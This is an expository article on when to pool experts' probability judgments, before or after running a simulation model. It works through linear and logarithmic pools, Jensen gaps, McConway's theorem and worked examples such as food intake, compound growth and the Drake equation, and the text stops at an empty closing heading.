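# Pooling Experts' Inputs Before a Model Runs or Their Forecasts Afterwards

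## What does it mean to pool experts before or after a model is run?

Expert elicitation means asking specialists about an uncertain quantity and recording their answers as numbers, usually as a probability distribution. Analysts use it when measurements are missing or come from the wrong population, as happens with new drugs, rare diseases and events twenty years away. Often the numbers are inputs to a simulation model, which is a set of equations or a computer program that turns them into a forecast.

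An input is an uncertain quantity that the model needs, such as a growth rate or the probability that one step of a plan succeeds, and the output is the forecast. Guidance on elicitation generally calls for several experts, who rarely agree, so the analyst has to combine their judgments to get one forecast. In early pooling, the analyst combines the experts' inputs and then runs the model once. In late pooling, the analyst runs the model once for each expert and then combines the outputs. The two methods can produce different forecasts from the same judgments and the same model.

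### What the experts supply

An expert can supply as little as a best guess, a single number for each input. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, describe two ways to measure a panel's uncertainty. An analyst can collect only best guesses and treat the spread between experts as the uncertainty, or ask each expert for a distribution. The paper recommends asking for distributions because they capture much more information, although this demands more of everyone.

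Few people can draw a probability distribution from scratch, so the facilitator asks each expert for a few percentiles. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below their 5th percentile, a 50% chance that it is below their 50th percentile, or median, and a 5% chance that it is above their 95th. The analyst then fits a standard distribution, such as the normal or lognormal, to these percentiles.

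Practitioners disagree about which percentiles to ask for. Cooke's classical method, a protocol that weights experts by their scores on questions with known answers, typically uses the 5th, 50th and 95th. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, thinks people judge tail percentiles such as the 5th and 95th badly. He prefers the routine in the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which he helped develop. In SHELF, the expert first writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then the median, then the quartiles, which divide each half of the distribution into two equally likely parts.

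The probability of a one-off event is an awkward input because the expert's answer is already a probability, and a range around it has no clear operational meaning. Hanea and colleagues still suggest asking for lower and upper bounds, to make experts think about how they might be wrong, but then using only the best estimate in the calculation.

### From inputs to a forecast

JCGM (2008), the joint committee behind the international guides on measurement uncertainty, writes a model as Y = f(X), where X is the list of inputs, Y is the output and f is the calculation that connects them. The calculation can be very short. In O'Hagan's case study, a British project on health care in 2035, the output was the number of long-term conditions among people aged 85 and over. The analysts calculated it from the rate of such conditions in 2012, the percentage change in that rate by 2035, and the size of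 the age group in 2035. They needed experts only for the change in the rate, and took the other two inputs from existing data and population projections.

If every input is a single number, the model returns a single number. If the inputs have distributions, the output has one too, determined by the model and the joint distribution of the inputs. Analysts can rarely work out this distribution by hand, so they usually use Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a random value for each input, with likelier values drawn more often, runs the model on those values and stores the result. After many thousands of draws, the stored results form a histogram that approximates the output distribution, and the analyst can read off its mean, its median or the chance of passing some threshold.

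In *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides* (2020), the European Food Safety Authority drew 100,000 values of an exposure factor and 100,000 values of a toxicity factor and multiplied them pair by pair. For the distinction between early and late pooling, one "run" of a model means the whole batch of draws.

EFSA's calculation assumed that the two factors were independent. An expert regards two inputs as independent if learning the true value of one would not change the expert's beliefs about the other. O'Hagan's example is the date of the next British general election and the date of the next lunar eclipse visible from his home. By contrast, better data on the toxicity of one chemical may well change what assessors believe about a closely related one (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018, *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*).

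An input's marginal distribution describes that input alone. The joint distribution describes all the inputs together, including how they depend on each other, so the marginals alone are not enough to reconstruct it. To learn about the dependence, a facilitator can ask conditional questions, such as what the expert's median for one input would be if another turned out to be high, but experts find these noticeably harder. The alternative is to redefine the inputs until the experts regard them as independent.

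### Three pooling rules

A pooling rule is a formula that combines several experts' distributions for the same quantity into one. Expert i assigns density fᵢ(x) to the value x and has weight wᵢ. Weights are never negative and add up to one, so with equal weights each of n experts gets 1/n. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) provides a test case with two normal distributions, one with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 and the other with mean 120 and standard deviation 5. The figures below use equal weights.

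The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the densities:

f(x) = w₁ f₁(x) + w₂ f₂(x) + … + wₙ fₙ(x)

Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, interpret a linear pool as treating the experts' distributions as alternatives, each with probability wᵢ of being the true one. To sample from the pool, the computer picks an expert at random with those probabilities and then draws from that expert's distribution. When two experts disagree sharply, the pooled distribution has two peaks, one near each expert's estimate. In the test case, the peaks are near 100 and 120, and the pooled standard deviation is about 12.7, larger than either expert's own.

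The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average of the densities, rescaled:

f(x) = k × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ

The constant k makes the total probability equal one. Because the pool multiplies the densities, a value that one expert considers very improbable stays improbable in the pool, and if any expert with positive weight gives a value zero density, the pool does too. Pooling two normal distributions that lie far apart produces a single peak between them, closer to the more confident expert's. In the test case, the pooled distribution has a mean of 116 and a standard deviation of about 6.3.

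Quantile averaging works on values and leaves the probabilities fixed. If Qᵢ(p) is the value that expert i gives for percentile p, then

Q(p) = w₁ Q₁(p) + w₂ Q₂(p) + … + wₙ Qₙ(p)

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, points to the simplicity of averaging quantiles. An analyst who has only each expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles can average each percentile across experts without fitting a curve. When two experts disagree sharply, the result has a single peak midway between them, and its width depends on the widths of their own distributions, regardless of how far apart they are. In the test case, the result is a normal distribution with mean 110 and standard deviation 7.5.

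### Four procedures

An analyst can apply these rules at different points in the calculation, so "we averaged the experts" may describe any of four procedures. An example from Benford and colleagues helps to distinguish them. A person's daily intake of a substance is its concentration in a food multiplied by the amount of that food the person eats each day. Suppose expert A's best guesses are 2 milligrams per kilogram and 0.1 kilograms a day, expert B's are 10 and 0.3, and the experts have equal weight.

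Averaging point estimates before running the model is quick. The analyst averages the two concentrations to get 6 milligrams per kilogram, averages the two amounts eaten to get 0.2 kilograms, and multiplies the two averages. The forecast is 1.2 milligrams a day, with no distribution around it.

Input-by-input pooling keeps the distributions:

1. Fit a curve to each expert's percentiles for concentration, and pool the curves into one.
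2. Do the same, separately, for the amount eaten.
3. Run the Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a concentration from one pooled distribution and, independently, an amount from the other.

With the linear pool, this amounts to picking an expert separately for each input, so about half the draws combine one expert's concentration with the other expert's amount. If each expert were certain of their best guesses, the possible intakes would be 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 3.0 milligrams, all equally likely, with a mean of 1.2. Neither expert would have forecast 0.6 or 1.0. The independence in step 3 is also not any particular person's judgment. O'Hagan remarks that when beliefs are pooled by formula, no person holds the pooled beliefs, and the facilitator or the client imposes the assumption of independence.

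In some fields, pooling experts' judgments on each input before the model runs is recommended practice. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, advise analysts who assess health technologies to question experts individually, fit a distribution to each expert's answers, and combine the distributions in a linear pool with equal weights for use in a decision model. They also want the elicitation to capture any dependence between inputs, which would be lost if each input were treated separately.

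Joint pooling is also early pooling, but it keeps each expert's inputs together. The analyst specifies each expert's joint distribution for concentration and amount, pools these distributions, and runs the simulation once on the result. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) gives the linear and logarithmic versions, which use the formulas above with x now standing for a complete set of input values. Under the linear pool, the simulation picks one expert for each draw and takes every input from that expert. In the example, the only possible intakes are then 0.2 and 3.0, and their mean is 1.6.

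In late pooling, the analyst runs the whole simulation separately on A's inputs and on B's, then pools the two resulting distributions of intake. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) describes a procedure of this type that Diamond and colleagues (2014) proposed for clinical trials. They drew 100,000 values from each participant's distribution for each treatment arm. For each draw they computed a relative risk, the risk in one arm divided by the risk in the other, and then they averaged the participants' relative-risk distributions. In the food example, A's forecast is 0.2 and B's is 3.0. A linear pool gives each forecast half the probability, so its mean is 1.6. This mean differs by 0.4 from the model's output at the average inputs, which is an instance of the Jensen gap.

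### Pooling by formula and by discussion

All four procedures use mathematical aggregation, in which the experts answer separately and a formula combines their answers. In behavioural aggregation, the experts talk until they can agree on a distribution. In a SHELF workshop, for example, the experts first make private judgments, which the facilitator then reveals for discussion. The group then agrees on the distribution that a rational impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion, which the members need not believe themselves.

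Delphi studies lie between these two approaches. Experts answer anonymously over two or more rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, but an analyst still has to pool their final distributions. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, also allow for mixtures of the two and consider no single process best in all circumstances.

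Discussion lets experts hear each other's reasons, and the resulting distribution can be attributed to someone, even if that person is imaginary. O'Hagan asks of every aggregate, "Whose probability distribution is this?", and he finds no answer when a formula produced it. But a senior or forceful member can dominate the discussion, and the wish for consensus can make the group overconfident. Experts who never meet avoid these problems, but they don't hear each other's reasons.

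Experts who meet can discuss a model's inputs or its outputs, so they still face the choice of when to pool. A panel might agree on each input and have the analyst run the model once, or each member might bring a forecast for the group to debate. In the EFSA pesticide assessment, the experts discussed both inputs and outputs. They agreed on distributions for the exposure and toxicity factors, the analysts ran the simulation during the three-day meeting, and the experts used the result as the starting point for their next judgment.

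When experts are pooled by formula, the question is how the order of pooling affects the forecast if the experts, their judgments, their weights and the model stay the same. In the food example, joint pooling and late pooling led to the same two possible intakes, and input-by-input pooling had the same mean as the forecast from averaged point estimates. It remains to ask whether these results hold for other models, for experts who give full distributions, and for pooling rules other than the linear pool, and which forecast is more trustworthy when two procedures produce different ones from the same judgments.

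## Why does averaging the experts' numbers first change the forecast?

In the food example, running the model on averaged inputs gave a forecast 0.4 milligrams below the average of the two experts' own forecasts. Such a gap can also occur in a model with only one input. Suppose two equally weighted experts estimate how fast a quantity will grow over the next ten years. The cautious expert expects 10% a year, and the optimistic expert expects 30%. The model is compound growth, f(r) = (1 + r)¹⁰, where r is the annual rate and the output is the final size as a multiple of the starting size.

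The cautious expert's rate gives a multiple of 2.59 and the optimistic expert's gives 13.79, so the average of the two forecasts is 8.19. If the analyst averages the rates first, the model runs at 20% and gives 6.19, about a quarter less.

The difference arises because growth compounds. The two experts' rates are each 10 percentage points from the 20% average, but raising the rate to 30% adds 7.59 to the multiple, while lowering it to 10% takes away only 3.60.

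### Jensen's inequality

The Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published the general result in 1906. A function is convex if a straight line joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For a convex function f and an uncertain input X,

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

where E stands for the average weighted by probability. The left side is the average of the outputs, the right side is the output at the average input, and the Jensen gap is the left side minus the right. In the growth example it is 8.19 − 6.19, or 2.00.

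For a concave function, which bends the other way, the gap is negative or zero. When it is negative, averaging the inputs first makes the forecast too high. *Performance in a variable world* gives a biological example, in which an animal's body is at 21°C for twelve hours and at 31°C for the next twelve. Its performance curve is concave over that range, so its average performance is lower than its performance at the average temperature of 26°C. The shortfall would be the same if 21°C and 31°C were two experts' predictions of the temperature.

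The gap is zero if the experts agree exactly or if the model is a straight line, as compound growth over a single year is when plotted against the growth rate. Over thirty years, the same two experts' forecasts average 1,319, while the model run at their average rate of 20% gives 237. Some models, such as an S-shaped adoption curve, bend upwards in one region and downwards in another. Whether averaging the inputs first raises or lowers the forecast then depends on where those inputs lie.

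When a model has several inputs, the effect of averaging them first depends on how the model combines them. *Explicit Tracking of Uncertainty Increases the Power of Quantitative Rule-of-Thumb Reasoning*, a cell biology paper, shows that the inputs' means are enough to find the average result when the calculation only adds or multiplies independent quantities, but not when it finds a proportion, X/(X + Y). In the paper's example, X has a mean of 0.1 and Y a mean of 0.9, both with lognormal distributions whose standard deviations equal their means. The proportion calculated from the means is 0.1, but its true average is about 0.144. The food model only multiplied its inputs, but averaging them first still changed the forecast because the inputs were not independent. The expert who gave the higher concentration also gave the higher amount eaten.

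### The size of the gap

An analyst can estimate the gap without running the model for each expert. Let m be the average input. Near m, a smooth function is approximately

f(x) ≈ f(m) + f′(m)(x − m) + ½ f″(m)(x − m)²

where f′ is the slope and f″, the second derivative, measures the curvature. Averaging both sides over the experts removes the slope term, since deviations from an average cancel out. The squared deviations average to the variance, which leaves

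average output ≈ f(m) + ½ f″(m) × variance

In the growth example, f″(r) = 90(1 + r)⁸, which is about 387 at a rate of 20%. Each expert's rate is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance is 0.01. The correction is half of 387 × 0.01, or about 1.93. Adding it to 6.19 gives an estimate of 8.13 after rounding, compared with a true average of 8.19.

The formula separates the two causes of the gap, the model's curvature and the experts' disagreement about the input. Doubling the distance between the experts' numbers roughly quadruples the gap. The formula is exact when f is quadratic. For other functions, *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality* (Liao and Berg, 2017) gives lower and upper bounds on the gap by replacing the curvature at m with the smallest and largest values of a related expression over the range of the input. For the two growth experts, these bounds are 1.56 and 2.43.

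The approximation uses the curvature at one point, so it becomes less accurate when the experts' numbers are far apart. If one expert expects the quantity to shrink by 20% a year and the other expects it to grow by 60%, the average growth rate is still 20%. The two forecasts now average 55.0, but the formula gives only 37.2.

A long upper tail can cause larger errors. Liao and Berg consider an input with an exponential distribution of mean 1 and the function e^(x/2). The true gap is 0.351, and the second-order formula gives 0.206. If the function is eˣ instead, the average output is infinite, because the model's output grows as fast as the probabilities shrink, but the formula still estimates it at 4.08. Mishra's (2026) *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* extends the formula with terms for skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis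 (tail weight). Mishra notes that the variance correction alone consistently leaves the estimate too low for an input with a long right tail and a function such as eˣ. The extra terms help with moderate skew, but not when the average is infinite.

### Averages depend on the units

The average of the experts' inputs depends on how the experts express them. Growth of 10% a year is equivalent to a doubling time of 7.27 years, and growth of 30% a year to a doubling time of 2.64 years. If the facilitator had asked for doubling times, the average would have been 4.96 years, which implies growth of about 15% a year and a ten-year multiple of 4.05.

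The table adds the continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of 1 + r and is common in economics and biology.

| Quantity averaged | Cautious expert | Optimistic expert | Average | Resulting multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 7.27 years | 2.64 years | 4.96 years | 4.05 |
| Continuous growth rate | 9.5% | 26.2% | 17.9% | 5.98 |
| Annual growth rate | 10% | 30% | 20% | 6.19 |
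| Ten-year multiple | 2.59 | 13.79 | 8.19 | 8.19 |

The highest result is twice the lowest, even though the experts' beliefs are identical in every row, because the rows use different kinds of mean. Averaging continuous rates gives the geometric mean of the two multiples, and averaging doubling times gives the harmonic mean of the continuous rates. Different means of the same numbers can be far apart even in ordinary data. Liao and Berg drew 100 random numbers between 10 and 100 and found an arithmetic mean of 54.8, a geometric mean of 47.5 and a harmonic mean of 39.1.

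There is often no natural choice of units. A drug's clearance rate and its half-life are equally reasonable inputs, as are a car's miles per gallon and gallons per mile. Similarly, experts who disagree about a discount rate could just as well state the discount factor.

Running the model separately for each expert removes the ambiguity about the input, because each expert's multiple is the same however the expert expressed the rate. The output is still ambiguous, because the single number that summarises the forecasts depends on the scale used to average them. Averaging the two multiples, 2.59 and 13.79, gives 8.19, while averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 5.98. The pair of forecasts, with probability one half each, is the same on any scale.

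### Thresholds

Decisions often depend on whether a quantity passes a limit, such as a hospital's capacity or the height of a flood wall. *The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2002) illustrates the danger of relying on averages with a statistician who drowns while crossing a river that is three feet deep on average.

Suppose the client wants to know whether the growing quantity will reach ten times its present size within ten years, which requires growth of at least 25.9% a year. At the averaged rate of 20%, it would grow to only 6.19 times its present size, so the forecast is that it will not reach ten. But one of the two experts expects it to grow to 13.79 times its present size, so with equal weights the pooled distribution gives the tenfold increase a probability of one half.

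The curvature formula misses the gap here. A yes-or-no output is 0 for every rate below 25.9% and 1 for every rate above it, so its graph is flat at 20% and its second derivative there is zero. The formula therefore estimates a gap of zero, when the true gap is 0.5. Averaging the experts' multiples doesn't help either, because the average, 8.19, is also below ten. An analyst needs the distribution of outputs to answer the question.

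Limits on the output have a milder effect of the same kind. Savage describes a company that stocks 5,000 units of a perishable antibiotic because monthly demand averages 5,000. If demand were 4,000 in half the months and 6,000 in the rest, the company would sell 4,000 units in the slow months but only the 5,000 it had in stock in the busy ones, an average of 4,500.

### Keeping the distributions

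In each case, the forecast changed because the analyst replaced a spread of values with a single number before running the model. Early pooling can avoid this by keeping the spread. If the analyst instead pools the experts' rates into a distribution, with a probability of one half on 10% and one half on 30%, the model can be run once on that distribution. Half of the draws give 2.59 and half give 13.79, so the mean is 8.19 and the chance of a tenfold increase is one half, the same as in late pooling.

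Late pooling can also go wrong if it reduces each expert's view to a single number. Suppose the cautious expert thinks growth rates of 5% and 15% are equally likely, and the optimistic expert thinks the same of 25% and 35%. Their average rates are still 10% and 30%, so an analyst who runs the model at each expert's average will again report 8.19. Running it on all four rates gives a mean of 8.77. The chance of a tenfold increase falls from one half to one quarter, because growth of 25% a year produces only a 9.31-fold increase. Part of the Jensen gap comes from disagreement between experts and part from each expert's own uncertainty. Asking only for best guesses discards the second part, whether pooling happens before or after the model runs.

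### The Fermi paradox

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that point estimates created the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the apparent emptiness of the sky and the expectation that a galaxy with so many stars should contain other civilisations. That expectation often rests on the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. The factors include the rate of star formation, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilisation remains detectable. Most users enter a single best guess for each factor.

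The paper begins with a toy model in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The point estimate for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. The probability that it has none is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the simulations.

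The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, since the factors are independent and their means multiply. Averaging first changes the probability of an empty galaxy because that probability is approximately e^(−N), which curves steeply. Many draws produce a small N, and those draws account for nearly all the probability of emptiness. The second-order formula gives about 2 × 10⁻³⁹, which is far too low.

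Sandberg and colleagues then examined dozens of published estimates of N, which range from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁸. Of these, 64% are above 100, and any one of those, taken at face value, would make an empty galaxy practically impossible. The researchers split the estimates into their factors, drew a published value at random for each factor, multiplied the draws, and repeated this many times. The resulting distribution has a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% of it lies below N = 1, which they treat as the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. They put the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe (N below 10⁻¹⁰) at 10%.

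They also ran the calculation with their own distributions for the factors. The mean was 27 million and the median 0.32, with a 52% chance of being alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance of being alone in the observable universe. This result depends heavily on the rate at which life begins, for which they used a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even when they set every other factor to its most optimistic published value, uncertainty about that rate alone left a 41% chance of an empty galaxy. Someone who thinks biology constrains the rate much more tightly need not accept these figures.

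Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, write that most scientists still regard the paradox as unresolved. They simulated a different model, which accounts for distance and how briefly humans have been listening, over wide ranges of its parameters. The median probability that Earth would have received a signal by now was below 0.42, and below 0.06 if life elsewhere typically takes as long to develop as it did on Earth.

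The literature calculation by Sandberg and colleagues pools estimates input by input. A single draw can combine one author's estimate for the origin of life with another's for the lifetime of civilisations, so the calculation can produce totals that nobody published. The lowest published N is three million times larger than 10⁻¹⁰, so the entire 10% chance of being alone in the observable universe comes from recombining the factors. Pooling the published totals instead would have put that chance at zero.

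For the galaxy, recombination matters less. Averaging e^(−N) over the published totals, with each total kept whole, gives at most about a 36% chance of an empty galaxy, because the 64% of totals above 100 contribute almost nothing. But the lowest estimate alone would contribute two percentage points if it were one of fifty with equal weight. Preserving the disagreement between authors is enough to make an empty galaxy a real possibility instead of a practical impossibility, whether the inputs or the forecasts are pooled. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the 30% depends on mixing one author's factors with another's.

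## When do pooling before and pooling after give the same answer?

In the food example, joint pooling and late pooling gave the same two possible intakes with the same probabilities. The two procedures agree for every model, however nonlinear, if the analyst uses the linear pool, gives each expert one fixed weight, and keeps each expert's inputs together.

### A short proof

Let Pᵢ be expert i's joint distribution for the inputs, and wᵢ the expert's weight. Take any statement about the output, such as "the intake is above 1 milligram", and let A be the collection of all input sets for which the model makes the statement true. The intake is above 1 milligram exactly when the inputs fall in A, so expert i's forecast gives the statement a probability of Pᵢ(A). Late pooling averages the forecasts:

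w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

Joint pooling starts with the pooled distribution P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ. Its forecast for a statement A about the output is P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A), which is also the result of pooling the experts' forecasts afterwards with the same weights. This holds for every statement about the output, so the two output distributions are identical.

This result holds for a model of any shape, including one with thresholds and sudden jumps. The model can also include chance events of its own, such as next summer's weather, if all the experts accept its probabilities for them. In a Monte Carlo simulation, late pooling uses the same kind of draws as joint pooling but groups them by expert first.

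The experts do have to accept the same model, because the model determines which input sets belong to A. Each expert also needs to keep the same weight throughout. An analyst might prefer to trust a chemist on concentrations and a dietician on the amounts people eat. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, see the appeal of weights that vary with expertise but point out that they can produce numbers that are not probabilities. Suppose one expert gives low, medium and high growth probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An analyst who follows the first expert on low growth and the second on high growth gets 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 1.4.

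Input-by-input pooling pools each input separately, so it avoids this problem if the weights vary only from one input to another. This is one reason to choose it when the experts have different specialities.

### McConway's theorem

Marginalizing a distribution means discarding detail from it. For example, adding up the probabilities in a joint distribution for rain and temperature over all temperatures leaves a distribution for rain alone. In 1981 the statistician Kevin McConway proved that, on a space with three or more points, only linear pools always give the same result whether an analyst marginalizes before or after pooling.

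Running a model discards detail in the same way. An intake of 0.6 milligrams can come from 2 milligrams per kilogram and 0.3 kilograms, or from 6 and 0.1, and a person who sees only the output can't tell which. The probability of an output is the total probability of all the input sets that produce it. So for any pooling rule that isn't linear, including the logarithmic pool, the order matters for some model and some set of judgments, even if the analyst keeps each expert's inputs together.

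*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes the simplest case. Event C happens if either of two mutually exclusive events, A and B, happens. An analyst can add each expert's probabilities for A and B and then pool the totals, or pool the experts' probabilities for each event first and then add the results.

This case also shows why only weighted averages will do. Suppose a rule D turns the experts' probabilities for an event into the pooled probability of that event, and let a and b be the lists of their probabilities for A and B. If the two calculations are to agree, then

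D(a + b) = D(a) + D(b)

Only weighted sums satisfy this equation for all such lists and always stay within the range from 0 to 1. (The full proof also shows that D must be the same for every event.) The argument works only if there is a third possible outcome besides A and B. With only two, such as success and failure, there is nothing to merge, so any rule meets the requirement.

Strictly, the theorem also assumes that the pool respects some form of unanimity. Genest (1984), in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property*, showed that without this assumption the pool can include a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the experts, and can even give some experts negative weights. An analyst who always gave 10% of the weight to a flat distribution would be using such a rule.

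Some people don't regard commuting with marginalization as a merit. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), Mr. X wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He asks two professors he has never met for the probability of each combination of where Nixon lives and whether he is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes seriously the possibility that Nixon is an extraterrestrial, Mr. X should give that professor no weight, even on the question of residence. If he had asked only about residence, he would not have known to discount that professor.

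The example is a good reason to read the experts' inputs before choosing the weights. But once Mr. X has chosen weights of 1 and 0, pooling before the model runs gives the same answer as pooling after.

### Two hurdles

Early pooling often means pooling one input at a time, and then it no longer gives the same answer as late pooling. Suppose a plan succeeds only if it clears two hurdles. Expert 1 gives each hurdle a 0.8 probability of being cleared, expert 2 gives each 0.2, and both regard the hurdles as independent. Expert 1's forecast is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and expert 2's is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With equal weights, late pooling and joint pooling both give 0.34. Input-by-input pooling averages the probabilities for each hurdle to 0.5, which gives a forecast of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

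To see where the difference comes from, let aᵢ and bᵢ be expert i's probabilities for the two hurdles, and ā and b̄ their weighted averages. Late pooling averages the products aᵢbᵢ, while input-by-input pooling multiplies the averages. The gap is

Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ − āb̄ = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄)

The right-hand side is the covariance of the two judgments across the experts. In the example, each expert is 0.3 from the average on both hurdles, in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The same formula accounts for the 0.4 milligrams in the food example, where the experts are 4 milligrams per kilogram and 0.1 kilograms from the averages.

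The gap is positive when the experts who are optimistic about one hurdle are also optimistic about the other. If expert 1 had instead given 0.8 and 0.2, and expert 2 had given 0.2 and 0.8, both would have forecast 0.16, and pooling their forecasts would also have given 0.16. Pooling input by input would still have given 0.25, so the gap would have been negative. If the experts agree about either hurdle, the gap is zero.

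When experts disagree only moderately, the two methods give similar answers. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (2013) use an example with two independent events. One expert gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives 0.8 and 0.6. Averaging the experts' joint probabilities puts the chance of both events at 0.365, while averaging the probabilities for each event and then multiplying gives 0.3575. But the gap can grow quickly with the number of steps. If the plan had five hurdles, and one expert still gave each a probability of 0.8 while the other gave each 0.2, late pooling would put the chance of success at 0.164 and input-by-input pooling would put it at 0.031.

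The model also affects which method gives the higher forecast. If clearing either of the two original hurdles were enough, the experts' forecasts would be 0.96 and 0.36, with an average of 0.66, and input-by-input pooling would give 0.75.

Input-by-input pooling also makes the forecast depend on how finely the analyst divides the plan, even when each expert's overall forecast stays the same. If the analyst asks the two experts only about the plan as a whole, their answers are 0.64 and 0.04, which average to 0.34. Dividing the plan into two hurdles gives 0.25, and dividing it into four equally difficult steps gives 0.20. As the steps become finer, the result falls towards 0.16.

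### Models that only add

A straight-line model has no Jensen gap, so pooling its inputs separately gives the same mean as pooling the forecasts, but the rest of the distribution may differ. Suppose a project has two costs, and the model adds them. Expert 1 puts each cost at 10, and expert 2 puts each at 20.

Under joint pooling, the total is 20 or 40, each with probability one half. The mean is 30 and the standard deviation is 10. Under input-by-input pooling, half the draws combine one expert's first cost with the other's second, so the total is 20 a quarter of the time, 30 half the time and 40 a quarter of the time. The mean is still 30, but the standard deviation falls to 7.1, and the chance that the project costs more than 35 falls from one half to one quarter.

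The difference again comes from covariance. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance. Here each variance is 25 and the covariance is also 25, so the joint pool has a variance of 100. Treating the pooled inputs as independent drops the covariance term and gives a variance of 50.

The effect becomes severe with more items. Suppose the budget has 100 items, and one expert again puts each at 10 while the other puts each at 20. Their totals are 1,000 and 2,000. Input-by-input pooling gives a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 50, so both experts' totals lie ten standard deviations from the mean. The simulation would almost never produce either expert's total.

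Input-by-input pooling can also overstate uncertainty. Suppose expert 1 is sure that the two costs are 10 and 20, and expert 2 is sure that they are 20 and 10. Both are then sure that the total is 30. Joint and late pooling give 30 with certainty, but input-by-input pooling gives a standard deviation of 7.1.

### When the experts agree on independence

In the hurdle example, both experts regard the hurdles as independent, but the joint pool makes them dependent. In the pool, the probability of clearing the first hurdle is 0.5 and the probability of clearing both is 0.34, so the probability of clearing the second after clearing the first is 0.34/0.5, or 0.68.

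For two experts, the covariance simplifies to w₁w₂(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂), which is zero only if one expert has all the weight or the experts agree about one of the hurdles. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) present this condition as a theorem in *Opinion Pooling* and trace it to Laddaga (1977) and Lehrer and Wagner (1983). *Combining Evidence* (2022) notes that, with a larger panel, pooling preserves independence if all the experts give one of the two events the same probability.

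The extra dependence comes from not knowing which expert is right. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. Someone who knew the bias would treat two tosses as independent. For someone who doesn't know it, a head on the first toss is evidence that the coin favours heads, and the probability of two heads is 0.34, as in the hurdle example.

In the same way, clearing the first hurdle is evidence for expert 1. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a result due to Raiffa (1968) on how the weights should change. The analyst multiplies each expert's weight by the probability the expert gave to what happened, then rescales. The weights go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, and the new forecast for the second hurdle is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, as the joint pool implied. An analyst who kept the weights equal would forecast 0.5. With fixed weights, then, linear pooling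 gives the same answer before or after running a model, but generally not before or after learning from new data.

Elkin and Pettigrew think the change of weights is sensible, since the expert who expected what happened now has the better record. The loss of independence troubles them more, and they cite an argument by Kyburg and Pittarelli (1996) that a group whose pool fails to preserve independence will accept a set of bets on which it is certain to lose money. However, a linear pool is a coherent set of probabilities, and bets priced by those probabilities alone can't guarantee a loss. The group can face a certain loss if it also prices bets by assuming the independence its members agree on. It might then buy a bet on clearing both hurdles for 0.34 and sell the same bet for 0.25, losing 0.09 whatever happens.

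Another defence is that a distribution nobody holds need not behave like a person's beliefs. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* attributes this argument to Lindley and to Genest and Zidek. Dietrich and List question whether a group should preserve every independence its members share. Some independence arises only because the probabilities happen to have certain values, and they find it more plausible to preserve only the independence that reflects the causal structure.

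The coin suggests a more practical test for a forecaster, which is to ask whether the expert who is right about one hurdle is probably right about the other. If so, for instance because the experts disagree about how competent the team is, the dependence in the joint pool reflects a real disagreement. The dependence is a defect if being right about the first hurdle doesn't make an expert more likely to be right about the second, as when one is an engineering test and the other a court ruling. An analyst would then want to allow for each expert being right about one hurdle. Whether 0.25 or 0.34 is closer to the truth depends on which case fits the panel.

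Genest showed that a rule that commutes with marginalization and preserves every independence the experts share must either copy one expert or ignore them all. Wagner (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, found that a rule that pools state by state and gives the experts equal weight cannot, with a few exceptions, preserve all the independence they share. But he found a natural way to preserve the independence of any fixed, finite list of variables. That is usually enough for a modeller, because the model has a fixed list of inputs. Pooling input by input keeps the inputs independent by construction, but it makes the answer depend on whether the pooling happens before or after the model runs.

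### The case for pooling premises first

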